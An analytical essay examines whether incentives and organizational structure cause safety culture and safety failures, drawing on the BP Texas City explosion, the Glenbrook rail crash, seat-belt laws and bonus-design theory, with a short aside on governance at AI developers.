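# Culture follows structure: incentives and organizational design as causes of safety failures

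## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Some sociologists, psychologists and safety officials think people's attitudes to safety come largely from their organization's pay schemes, reporting lines, budgets and performance measures. They apply this to accidents that no broken part fully explains, in organizations that run dangerous technology, such as hospitals, airlines, refineries and nuclear power stations. Investigators often trace such accidents to the organization's culture and recommend changing it. Proponents of the claim think anyone who wants different attitudes should start by changing the pay schemes, budgets and other arrangements that shape them.

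Ted Baker, who chairs the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, England's investigator of patient safety failures, gives the plainest recent statement of the view in *Culture follows structure* (2026). He reviewed thirty years of major patient safety inquiries and found a call for cultural change near the end of each. Health service organizations responded with leadership programs, frameworks and pledges, but the same failures returned, sometimes in the same places. Baker calls this "the exhortation problem". Exhortation means trying to change conduct through appeals, training or value statements without changing structure. He argues that it fails because culture is "an emergent property of the structural conditions in which people work". Culture "tends to follow" when those conditions change, but reverts if they stay the same. On this account, staff who keep quiet about a danger are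 adapting sensibly to their workplace, as are managers who explain away a poor result because they expect the regulator to punish it.

Baker says aviation, nuclear power and rail did better because they built safety into the formal running of the organization and regulators made it compulsory. These industries hold named senior leaders accountable for safety, use a formal process to find hazards before they do harm, and check that the precautions work. Promoting openness and learning depends on these measures, but the National Health Service (NHS) has mostly tried it without them. For instance, the NHS appoints guardians to whom staff can bring concerns, but has not made sure that raising a concern is safe or that anyone acts on it.

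Baker writes from his experience of visiting hundreds of NHS organizations as Chief Inspector of Hospitals, and he gives no figures. The repeated inquiries are decent evidence that urging people to do better fails, but much weaker evidence that structural change would succeed. By his own account, the NHS has not seriously tried structural change, and the industries he admires also changed their equipment and training over the same decades.

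### Structure and culture

Structure means the formal arrangements of an organization: who reports to whom, who decides, who gets what budget, and what managers measure and reward. Baker uses the word more broadly. His list of the best hospitals' structural features includes leaders who asked hard questions and staff who believed that raising a concern would make a difference. Most people would call that shared belief culture. If structure includes shared beliefs, "culture follows structure" becomes true by definition and nobody can test it.

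Culture here means the shared practices of a named group, with the sense that this is how one ought to do things there. This definition draws on Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University who has long studied industrial accidents. In *The use and abuse of culture* (2018), a talk to safety professionals, he settled on the everyday phrase "the way we do things around here". (*What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, credits the phrase to the Confederation of British Industry in 1990, but the psychologist James Reason's *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) quotes it from a 1983 *Fortune* article.) Hopkins insists that speakers name the group they mean by "around here", because a work crew and the corporation above it may have different cultures. The phrase also implies "ought", as people's reactions show when someone breaks the pattern. Signs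 on Hopkins's campus tell cyclists to dismount, but none do and nothing happens, so dismounting is not part of the culture there, even if the university's rules require it.

Others define culture as more than practices. In a leaflet on "culture for safety", the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, treats visible behavior as the surface of culture, with shared basic assumptions underneath that an investigator has to infer. A new bonus scheme can change what people do fairly quickly but may leave their assumptions unchanged. Hopkins's definition therefore makes it easier to show that culture follows structure, though a skeptic may fairly reply that only behavior changed.

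Even when culture is defined as practices, it can be confused with its cause. In describing the punctuality of railways, Hopkins treats the close monitoring of drivers first as part of the culture and then as the structure that created it.

### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" entered nuclear regulation in 1986, when the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) used it in a report on the Chernobyl accident (IAEA, 1998). INSAG expanded on the term in 1988 and devoted a report to it, *Safety Culture*, in 1991. In the foreword, INSAG admitted that there was "no consensus on the meaning of Safety Culture". The report defines it, in what is still the most quoted definition, as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures that nuclear plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by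 their significance".

INSAG named two components of safety culture: a framework within the organization, which is management's responsibility, and the attitude of staff in responding to that framework. The IAEA's later guidance, *Safety Culture*, even advised technical service firms to use an incentive system to encourage safety proposals from their staff. Reason called INSAG's definition something of a "motherhood" statement, since it describes an ideal but not how to achieve it.

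Hopkins also objects that safety is not an overriding priority for most organizations and cannot be, since a company that put it above everything else would go out of business. It follows "as a matter of logic", he says, that most organizations have no safety culture. Yet people recite the definition and then discuss whether a company's safety culture is good or bad. Hopkins would drop the term.

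His conclusion depends on a strict reading of the definition. The definition can also mean that safety issues take priority in proportion to their significance, so that a grave issue stops production but a trivial one waits. More organizations could pass that test, but someone would have to decide which issues are grave. The anthropologist Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants, thought this decision was the crux. People also use "safety culture" loosely to mean any group's attitudes to safety, good or bad. "Safety climate" is a narrower term for employees' shared perceptions of how much safety counts at work, which researchers measure by questionnaire.

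### Three uses of "culture" in talk about safety

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), a review of this literature, the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey counted over 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the decade before. She found three different uses of "culture" in them.

Some treat culture as a causal attitude, a set of individual values and beliefs that make people act safely or unsafely. On this view, a survey can measure culture and training can improve it. Silbey's history of the term gives an example of how such explanations can go wrong. After the disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Federal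 inspectors, who had earlier declared that plant in good working order, found hundreds of long-standing willful violations.

Other writers treat culture as engineered organization. They study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations. They argue that backup systems, decisions made on the spot, heavy training and learning from error make these operations reliable. Silbey credits them with examining how organizations actually operate, but thinks they too treat culture as uniform and as something managers can shape at will.

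Silbey herself is among those who see culture as emergent and indeterminate. In this view, people make and remake culture in their everyday work, and nobody can build it to a specification. Culture also shapes which signals people notice and which they dismiss as routine.

The claim that culture follows structure opposes the idea of culture as causal attitude. It is a version of the idea of culture as engineered organization, since Hopkins tells managers that with the right structure and resources "you'll get the culture you want". Silbey would not share his confidence. Baker's word "emergent" is misleading here because he means that culture arises from working conditions in a way that leaders can steer, whereas Silbey uses the same word to deny that they can. The French safety researcher Le Coze, in his 2019 survey of the debate, *How safety culture can make us think*, places Hopkins and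 Silbey together among the critics of safety culture. Both think that talk of attitudes puts the burden on individual workers and hides their superiors' decisions. Silbey adds that the literature scarcely mentions power or conflicting interests. She would look for safety in countervailing centers of power inside and outside the firm, which are also structural remedies, though she expects less predictable results from them.

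### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that culture follows structure do not all assert the same thing, and evidence for one version may do nothing for another.

The weak claim is that structure, such as reporting lines and budgets, can contribute to accidents alongside culture. Few people in the field would deny this, and INSAG's two components already imply it. One well-documented accident to which a budget cut or a misplaced reporting line contributed is enough to support it.

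The strong claim is that structure largely determines culture. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019) quotes the first page of Hopkins's 2019 book, where he writes that an organization's structure determines its culture "to a large extent". Accident stories alone cannot establish this. The claim would need evidence that similar people behave differently under different structures, or that a culture changed after a reorganization and stayed changed. Organizations with the same structure but very different cultures would count against it.

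In 1995, a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although airlines fly much the same aircraft with crews trained to very similar standards. Reason attributes most of this gap to differences in safety culture. But he did not hold pay, maintenance budgets or the strictness of regulators constant, so an advocate of the strong claim could attribute it to those factors instead.

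The practical claim is that, whatever determines culture, structure is the part that people can change on purpose. This could be true even if the strong claim is false. Suppose that a company's habits came mostly from its founders or from the country it works in. Its board could not change those, but it could change the bonus scheme this year. Schein (2014), a paper by the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, gives a small example. Persuasion and rules had failed to get enough doctors to wash their hands. Then someone asked the doctors why, and they said that it was inconvenient and took too much time. Their answers led to the easy hand-washing boxes that now hang all over hospitals, and no one had to settle where the doctors' habits came from.

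One difficulty with the practical claim is that somebody has to want the change. Hopkins says that structures reflect the priorities of top leaders, which in turn depend on regulators, public opinion, shareholders and markets. A chief executive who set up a bonus scheme to increase production is unlikely to abolish it for the sake of safety. "Can be changed on purpose" therefore means changed by someone with both the power and a reason to do it, and that person may be outside the organization.

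### Where the idea comes from

The practical claim goes back to Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar who compared national and organizational cultures and separated values from practices. He wrote that changing adults' values in an intended direction is extremely difficult, if not impossible. He also wrote that collective practices depend on structures and systems, and that managers can influence these practices more or less predictably by changing the structures and systems. Reason quoted the passage in 1997, and Hopkins read it to his audience in 2018.

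Reason noted that academics tend to say a culture is something an organization *is*, while managers prefer to think of it as something an organization *has* and can therefore change. He sided with the managers and divided safety culture into parts that could be engineered, starting with people's willingness to report their own mistakes. His main example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the American space agency NASA runs for pilots and others in aviation. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days avoids a fine or suspension if the violation involved no crime, accident or lack of competence and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. NASA itself has no power to punish pilots. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. Reason does not separate the effect of the immunity from that of growing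 air traffic or of pilots hearing about the scheme, but the rise is what one would expect if fear of punishment had kept people silent.

At the end of the chapter, Reason qualified this view. He wrote that a company can have every engineered part and still lack a safety culture, and that to that extent the academics are right that culture is something an organization is. Yet the questions he would ask a complacent manager are mostly about structure. They include how many levels separate the person who handles safety information from the chief executive, what that person's budget is, and whether a safety post is a good career move or a place to put people whose careers are over.

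Hopkins, in *Organising for Safety* (2019), went further and called structure the real source of organizational culture. He argues that "hearts and minds" campaigns seldom work because they leave structure unchanged. In his account, decentralized organizations let profit and production take precedence over safety, while central control of risk favors what he calls operational excellence. His cases come from oil, mining and the Australian Air Force.

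### Why the question arises for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often present their culture as a safeguard, telling the public that their staff understand the dangers and care about them. That may well be true, but if the strong claim is right, those attitudes will last only as long as pay, authority and budgets support them. The practical claim alone gives an outsider reason to ask who can delay or stop a model's release, whom that person reports to, and whose pay depends on the release going ahead. Hospitals hire people who want to do no harm, and Baker complains that many of them stay silent anyway. The same could happen at a developer that hires people for their concern about safety and expects them to resist bad incentives.

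## The argument, premise by premise

The argument for changing structure first has four steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. People attend to what their managers measure, fund and reward.
2. Conduct that managers sustain in this way becomes normal, and people's beliefs move to fit it.
3. Appeals that leave the measures, funds and rewards alone do not last.
4. So anyone who wants a different culture should change the structure first.

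Most of the examples below come from Hopkins, who chose them to persuade. None compares similar workplaces with and without the change, and he seldom gives figures.

### Premise 1: people attend to what managers measure, fund and reward

Nobody at work can attend to everything, so people watch what their superiors watch. Hopkins adopts Schein's idea that leaders create cultures through what they notice, measure, control and reward. His main example is the railways of New South Wales, Australia, where trains had to run within three minutes of the timetable. Many staff had the sole job of keeping trains punctual, and senior managers received the figures twice a day, after each peak hour. A driver who ran late had to explain himself to a supervisor. One remembered being asked, "You lost time, son? Where?" If the supervisor wasn't satisfied with the answer, a more senior manager took over, and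 in extreme cases the driver was fined or suspended for the day.

On 2 December 1999, a commuter train ran into the back of the Indian Pacific, a long-distance passenger train, at Glenbrook in the Blue Mountains. Seven passengers died and 51 were injured. According to Railway Gazette, staff had cleared both trains past a red signal. The Indian Pacific then stopped at the next red signal, where its driver could not call the signal box because the trackside phone was damaged. The signaller and the controller assumed the Indian Pacific had moved on and let the commuter train through.

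Hopkins says that the second driver was speeding to make up time. The official inquiry's final report, on the NSW Parliament website, instead links the wish for punctuality to the signaller and the train controller, who failed to see the danger. This version supports premise 1 at least as well as Hopkins's does. Supervisors visited the signal boxes only at peak hours and checked only punctuality. With one possible exception, they did not know how to work a signal box, so they could not have checked anything else.

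Some train timetables cannot be met without speeding. In the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Unachievable train timetables*, a confidential informant describes a schedule that left at most ten seconds to cover 774 meters. The train would have had to average 279 km/h where the limit was 75. After an earlier disaster at Waterfall, in New South Wales, the railway had lengthened one running time from eight minutes to nine because drivers could not meet the shorter time within the speed limit. If those drivers had only been told to slow down, they would still have had a schedule they could not meet.

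One objection is that people also attend to things nobody measures. The Glenbrook inquiry reports that no passenger died in a train accident in New South Wales between 1926 and 1948, although the written rules were poor. It credits long training under experienced colleagues and the pride of the workers, many of whom came from railway families. But the training depended on having enough staff. Between 1983 and 2000 the railway cut its workforce of 40,300 by more than half while passenger numbers rose, and experienced workers no longer had time to teach newcomers. Budgets therefore explain why the teaching declined, but not the pride, which witnesses said was still there after the cuts.

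### Premise 2: conduct becomes normal and beliefs follow

Hopkins (2014), in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, takes his mechanism from the social psychologist Leon Festinger, who held that people crave "internal consistency" and dislike believing one thing while doing another. If an employer controls what they do, their beliefs have to change to match.

Hopkins gives the example of seat belts. He remembers when people thought the few who wore them were fusspots. Then many countries made belts compulsory and fined drivers who refused. People grumbled, then buckled up out of habit, and eventually came to think that belts were a good idea. Conduct could change very fast. FutureLearn reports that the share of drivers wearing belts in Britain rose from 37% in February 1982 to 93% in February 1983, when the law came in.

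Some evidence suggests that beliefs followed. *Seat belts opinion effects law induced use* compares a survey of 368 people in 1971 with one of 526 car owners in 1976, after belts had become compulsory. On average, the later group thought better of belts and found them much less uncomfortable and inconvenient. People who had started wearing them because of the law had become more favorable, as premise 2 predicts, but those who still refused had become more hostile. A company that imposes a procedure without securing compliance could likewise end up with worse attitudes than before. Some of the converts may also have changed their minds because belts were more comfortable than they expected, rather than from a desire for consistency.

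The psychology is less settled than Hopkins implies. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and researchers check whether that opinion then changes. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts a larger change in people who felt free to refuse, because people under orders have an excuse for the mismatch. Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, ran the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Opinions shifted compared with those of people who wrote a neutral essay, but having a choice made no significant difference. This is awkward for the theory but helps Hopkins's argument, because the examples in it all involve compulsion. However, writing an essay is very different from working under a rule for years.

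A comparison of two seat-belt laws is harder for him to explain. In *Cultural Context and the Impact of Traffic Safety Legislation*, Hayden studied similar laws that took effect in Illinois and Yugoslavia in 1985. In Illinois the public objected, opponents went to court and the police hardly enforced the law. In Yugoslavia nobody challenged it and the police enforced it strictly. Yet compliance was much greater in Illinois. If fines produced the habit, we would expect greater compliance in Yugoslavia.

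A defender could reply that rules work through groups. Nadler (2017) argues that law can shape a group's values and norms, which then influence what its members think. But in that case a group's existing norms help determine whether a fine works, so culture is part of the cause.

Hopkins maintains that organizations can override national culture if they try hard enough. Shell was having vessels built in a Korean shipyard and worried about the high death rate in Korean yards. As Hopkins tells it, Shell wrote into the contract that the senior manager of any area where someone died would be sacked immediately. After the first death, the manager was sacked, and safety behavior changed "just like that".

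He gives no death rates from before or after. In his written version, Shell also supervised the contract closely, so the sackings may not fully explain the improvement. He attributes the deaths to Korea's stage of economic development rather than its culture, and says that people in Britain behaved the same way in the 19th century. If he is right, the shipyard is not an example of structure overcoming national culture. It is decent anecdotal support for premise 1, but it doesn't show whether the managers' beliefs changed.

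### Premise 3: appeals alone do not last

A few months before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, BP ran a program to change its safety culture. According to Hopkins, who studied the accident, workshops taught staff to notice warning signs, even weak ones. Staff became good at this and started to report what they saw. But BP had allocated no extra resources to deal with the reports, so they led to no action, and staff quickly became disillusioned.

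Hopkins explains such failures by what people learn on the job. Major accidents are so rare that almost nobody has experienced one, whereas people face constant pressure for output from bonuses, supervisors and quarterly results. A drilling crew that relies on one barrier in a well, where it should have two or three, nearly always avoids an accident. The crew concludes from this experience that one is enough, which makes it harder to persuade them otherwise with a talk about vigilance.

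The BP workshops are an odd example of a failed appeal, though, because staff did learn to see danger and did speak up. Management failed to respond well, so the case shows that training needs money behind it, which is a weaker point than that training is useless. The seat belt example has a similar weakness. Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018), a blog post on Hopkins's work, repeats his view that campaigns had little effect until the fines came. But 37% of British drivers were already wearing belts a year before the law, so something other than the fines must have persuaded them.

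Premise 3 still holds if it means only that appeals do not last on their own. Hopkins wants the oil industry to tell stories about its worst accidents, as air traffic controllers do about the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. When something remotely resembling the start of an accident happened while he was working with controllers in Melbourne, everyone was talking about Überlingen. But air traffic control also records, charts and studies every case in which two aircraft come too close together, so the story reinforces something the organization already measures. Hopkins's account does not show how alert controllers would be with the counting but without the story.

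### Premise 4: change structure first

The first three premises do not fully establish the fourth. Even if appeals fail on their own, a company could make them while also changing its structure. Hopkins fills the gap by arguing that, in practice, structure is the part leaders can change. For instance, they can set up a system to monitor whether staff follow a procedure, even one the staff consider redundant. He also expects quick results, because he thinks cultures begin to change as soon as managers face consequences. He thought it was nonsense when an eminent speaker said that changing the culture of a big organization takes five to seven years. His main evidence for the speed of change is the shipyard.

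Structure can also produce the wrong culture. The New South Wales railways measured punctuality and got it, but according to the Glenbrook inquiry, staff became so fixed on it that they could no longer judge an abnormal situation objectively. Hopkins would answer that the railways should have measured something better, as air traffic control does. That is reasonable, but it means that how well "structure first" works depends on what the organization chooses to measure.

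The inquiry drew a different lesson from the crash. It held that staff attitudes can keep a good risk management system from working properly, and that listing hazards and controls does little to promote a safety culture. It wanted employees to share a belief in the importance of safety. Yet some of its evidence supports the structural explanation. One driver reported a defective signal, and when an electrician found nothing wrong with it, the railway charged the driver with making a mischievous report. A shared belief in openness would be unlikely to survive many such charges.

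Finally, somebody at the top has to want the change. Hopkins told Safety Solutions that without that, "It's hopeless, you won't get anywhere", and he suggested quitting. Why leaders choose one structure over another is a separate question.

### Culture as description and as explanation

Investigators said that the Texas City refinery had a culture of "casual compliance", meaning that people followed rules when it suited them. Hopkins thinks this is useful as a description because it groups many separate lapses together and leads people to ask why they happen. The cause might be an incentive to take shortcuts, a lack of supervision or badly written procedures, all of which a company can fix.

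The phrase is much less useful as an explanation. Saying that workers broke rules because they had a culture of breaking rules adds very little. If an investigator calls that culture the root cause, the inquiry is likely to stop there and leave the workers with the blame.

The Glenbrook inquiry shows how much such a label can leave out. Railway staff often did not follow the operating rules, but trainers and trainees could not agree on what the rules meant. Trainers would leave the classroom to phone head office for a ruling, which could depend on who picked up. Some rules were so restrictive that staff had to break them to do their jobs. In Queensland, after the railway rewrote some rules and explained their purpose, employees with 20 to 40 years' service said they finally understood them.

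Hopkins allows that culture can explain what an individual does. A new worker who wants to wear a safety harness may leave it off because his workmates scoff at him. His point is that investigators shouldn't stop at culture. The same applies to structure, since an investigator who blames "the incentives" without saying which ones, and who set them, has also stopped too early.

### Is organizing part of culture?

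Robert Long, an Australian consultant in the social psychology of risk, thinks the whole argument is backwards. In *Structure Does NOT Create Culture*, he says that organizing is a subset of culture, not its driving force. In his view, people design a bonus scheme or a reporting line according to what they already believe about work, authority and trust.

Strictly, this should mean that neither causes the other, since one is part of the other. But Long says in *Manufacturing a worldview to fit safety* that culture creates structure, and in *Culture About Much More Than Structure* (2019) that organizational structures are a small part of what creates culture, which gives them some causal role.

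Parts of a culture can still affect one another, which is easier to see by following Hopkins's own rule of naming the group. Senior railway managers asked for punctuality figures twice a day, and this practice was part of their culture. For the signallers and drivers, it was a condition imposed by others, so it makes sense to ask whether it changed how they worked.

Long's main counterexample is the Dreaming, the foundation of Indigenous Australian religion, which he says English colonization failed to alter despite the structure it imposed. A religion that communities have handed down for thousands of years is very different from a habit of wearing a harness at work. The example counts against Hopkins's broad claim that organizations can override national cultures, but premise 4 requires only the narrower claim that employers can change how people do their jobs.

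## Bonuses and performance measures: the oil company evidence

Investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery obtained the company's budgets, bonus formulas and internal emails. These records provide unusually full evidence on whether people attend to what their managers measure, fund and reward.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting one of the refinery's units overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapor exploded, probably ignited by an idling vehicle, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The main official account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The report attributes the explosion to failures at every level of BP and notes that most of the casualties had no need to be near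 the unit during the restart.

At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP also set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. The agency noted in a press release that finding the causes of the explosion was not part of the panel's job. Pitcher reported in Personnel Today that BP strongly disagreed with many of the agency's findings but promised to consider the recommendations.

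### Budget cuts

Maintenance spending at Texas City fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. After BP and Amoco merged, BP's chief executive told the business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25%. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to the target. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that the refinery saved money on inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings.

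Cost pressure may create the kind of culture that might seem to explain the obedience at Texas City. An internal BP review in 2002 found that the refinery's prevailing culture was to accept cost cuts without challenge. In 2004, three BP engineers wrote about three incidents in 2000 at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, where cost pressures had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and "eventually staff stopped asking". On this account, the cuts came before the silence. The refinery head who refused shows that the same pressure doesn't silence everyone.

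In 2002, engineers designing a flare for a neighboring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve the unit that later exploded. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because $150,000 was only the saving on the pipe and connecting the unit would have cost extra. The manager didn't know whether regulators would ever require the connection. Amoco had also been reluctant to pay in 1993, when it turned down a $400 million project that would have replaced all the refinery's stacks of the kind this unit used.

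The Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from a safety project to cut costs, though it thought BP had not always provided enough. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but a large part of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In late 2004, BP's refining leadership asked for another 25% cut. The head of Texas City argued that this was too deep and won back less than half of the money.

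### What BP paid people for

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost accounted for 50% of the bonus at Texas City and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which is the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers and leaves out deaths. Senior managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and the environment together usually counted for less than 20%.

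These measures covered personal safety, the prevention of frequent small injuries such as those from slips and falls, but none covered process safety, the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions.

The Baker Panel gives safety a larger share, reporting that bonuses at BP's refineries typically depended 30% on safety, 40% on business performance and 30% on site-specific goals. Both accounts may be right, because the panel did its review in 2006 and described BP's general framework, whereas the federal investigators described Texas City before the explosion. The panel also reports that a plant manager's target bonus was 40% of base pay, while an hourly worker typically got about 6%.

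Putting the two reports together gives a rough idea of what each part was worth to a plant manager:

| Part of the bonus | Texas City weights | Typical BP weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or business performance | 20% of base pay | 16% of base pay |
| Safety | 4% of base pay | 12% of base pay |
| Everything else | 16% of base pay | 12% of base pay |

Suppose the manager earns a base salary of $200,000 (an invented figure) and can meet his cost target only by putting off repairs. Assume for simplicity that he gets all or none of each part of his bonus, and that the business part depends entirely on cost. With the Texas City weights, he gains $40,000 by postponing the repairs. If more workers than usual get hurt that year and he misses the injury target, he loses $8,000 and is still $32,000 ahead. With the typical BP weights, he gains $32,000 and risks $24,000. Under either set of weights, a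 corroded pipe doesn't reduce his bonus until it hurts someone or stops production.

Neglect can also hurt the business results. In March 2004, a pipe at Texas City ruptured after an inspector's recommendation to examine the piping was not followed, and the fire did $30 million of damage. But the damage may come after the manager has left. Texas City had nine plant managers in the decade after 1997. Consultants from the Telos Group, who surveyed the refinery's safety culture a few months before the explosion, noted that injuries counted against managers "on their current watch", while the results of neglected equipment might appear under a different manager.

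The investigators did not show that any manager made this calculation. The head of the refinery commissioned the Telos survey and asked his superiors for more money, though his bonus gave him little reason to do either.

### A measure that left the bonus formula

Texas City did keep figures on process safety. One was the share of process safety tasks that staff had closed, such as fixing a hazard found in a review. That share was 95% in 2002. BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 it had fallen to 79%, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

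This is better evidence than most accident stories provide, because it compares the same workplace before and after a change in what managers rewarded. But there are only two measurements, both from one site. BP also reorganized the refinery in those years, changed its managers and pressed it to save money, any of which could have slowed the work. Leaks and other unintended releases rose from 399 to 607 a year in the same period, but aging equipment may explain much of the increase.

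### Injury rates as the measure of safety

BP's Texas City refinery was getting safer by the measure on which BP paid bonuses. In July 2004, its managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive, though three workers died in accidents there that year. The refinery's own safety plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed there in the next 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that their safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. He also thanked them for efforts that had led BP's head of refining to raise everyone's bonus scores.

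Injury rates distorted pay and also misled executives about safety. A BP vice-president told the investigators that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved. The rate would have misled them even if nobody's bonus had depended on it. Removing a bad measure from the bonus plan is therefore not enough if senior managers still use it to judge whether a plant is safe.

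The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, also relied on injury rates. Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report* quotes the investigators' criticism that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high and so paid less attention to preventing rare catastrophes.

Five years after Texas City, the drilling contractor Transocean made a similar mistake. Its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its 2011 proxy statement, the company still told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its rates of recordable incidents and their potential severity. Senior executives received safety bonuses, which they gave to a fund for the victims' families after a public outcry.

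A low injury rate may also mean that people are hiding injuries. *Practices, preferences, and understandings of rewarding to improve safety in high-risk industries* (Houette and Mueller-Hirth, 2022) reviews earlier research and reports that paying for low injury rates has led to under-reporting. BP's own investigators wrote after the 2004 fire that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes".

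### Why easy measures crowd out hard ones

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how a sensible bonus for one task can harm performance on another. Suppose a manager divides his effort between cutting costs (t₁) and preventing explosions (t₂). The company pays him a salary plus b₁ for each unit of measured cost-cutting and b₂ for each unit of measured prevention. In the simplest case, both kinds of effort are equally tiring, so his burden, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on their total.

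He adds effort until the pay for one more unit equals the extra burden of that unit, C′(t₁ + t₂), which is the same for both tasks. So if b₁ is larger than b₂, he spends all his effort on cutting costs and none on preventing explosions (t₂ = 0), however much the company cares about explosions. A higher b₁ makes him work harder, but only at cutting costs.

Real jobs are less extreme. A manager who has spent all morning on the budget may welcome an hour on pipework, and some safety work also saves money. But as long as the two tasks compete for his time, a bigger reward for one takes effort away from the other.

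The company can reward prevention too, if it can measure how well people do it. If it can't, it may do better with a weaker reward for cost-cutting, or even a flat salary, because people do some useful work without a bonus. It can also give the two tasks to different people, so that the person in charge of preventing explosions has no cost target.

Texas City only partly fits this theory. BP could measure some of its process safety work, including equipment inspections and relief valve tests, but it left those measures out of its bonus plans. That omission is easier to fix than the problem of rewarding work nobody can measure.

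### Accidents and leading indicators as bonus measures

Paying managers a bonus for avoiding explosions does little to reward careful management, because a negligent manager will usually get through the year without an explosion too. Suppose that a well-run refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and a neglected one has a 1 in 100 chance. The careful manager gets the bonus 99.9% of the time and the negligent one gets it 99% of the time. If the bonus is $8,000, being careful earns a manager an average of $72 more a year. Even after five years, a negligent manager has a 95% chance of a clean record.

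Holmström and Milgrom's model also gives a reason to keep such a bonus small. For a single task where one unit of effort is worth one dollar to the company, the best reward per unit is

b = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

where r is how much the employee dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes tiring, and σ² is how much luck affects the measure. The more the result depends on luck, the less the company should pay for it, because employees want compensation for gambling with their income. The formula assumes that luck pushes results up and down in a bell curve, which is a poor description of explosions, but the point about luck carries over to them.

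Safety specialists therefore recommend leading indicators, which measure whether precautions are working before an accident happens, such as the share of equipment inspections done on time or safety tasks closed. Lagging indicators, such as injuries and leaks, count what has already gone wrong. Leading indicators avoid the main fault of measuring safety by accidents, because they change every month and depend much more on what a manager does.

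Counts of completed inspections and tasks can't guarantee that the work was done well. The Baker Panel warned that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date. At Texas City, managers habitually checked items off lists without doing the work. In 1994, an engineer wrongly concluded that a contractor had examined all the pipes leading from the relief valves in the unit that later exploded, but the contractor had left out the pipe from the tower. Staff used his conclusion to close a safety task from the year before, which would have counted as a success in any tally of closed tasks.

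Deadlines create a similar problem. In 2003, another safety review called for a check of the unit's relief valves, with a target date of 31 March 2005. Nobody had done the check by the day of the explosion, but it was not yet overdue, so a manager paid to avoid overdue tasks would have lost no pay.

The British safety regulator suggests that companies compare leading and lagging indicators. If inspections are on time but leaks keep rising, either the inspections are poor or the company is inspecting the wrong things. This helps with leaks, of which Texas City had hundreds. It helps much less with a kind of failure that has never happened, because there are no past failures to compare with the leading indicators.

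### Money or approval

Hopkins and Sarah Maslen, a fellow sociologist at the Australian National University, asked what a good bonus plan would look like. For their book *Risky Rewards* (2015), they studied bonus arrangements in eleven companies in hazardous industries, including oil, gas, chemicals and mining. They interviewed people at the companies, observed their work and read company documents, focusing on whether incentives affected senior managers' daily decisions (Maslen and Hopkins, *Do incentives work?*, 2014).

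They conclude that incentives change managers' priorities and conduct, but not only because managers want the money. People also want approval and want others to value their contribution. *Paying Bonuses for Safety* (Maslen and Hopkins, 2014), a conference paper on the same research, adds the need to belong. On this view, economists who treat managers as self-interested calculators are right to expect bonuses to affect behavior but have missed much of the reason.

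If Maslen and Hopkins are right, the dollar calculation above is incomplete, because managers also learn from a bonus plan what their superiors value. A measure with a weight of 10% may get a lot of attention if executives praise people for it. This could explain why Texas City's closure rate fell after BP dropped it from the formula, even though the money at stake for most workers was trivial. With a weight of 10% and a bonus of 6% of base pay, an hourly worker's whole safety bonus came to 0.6% of base pay.

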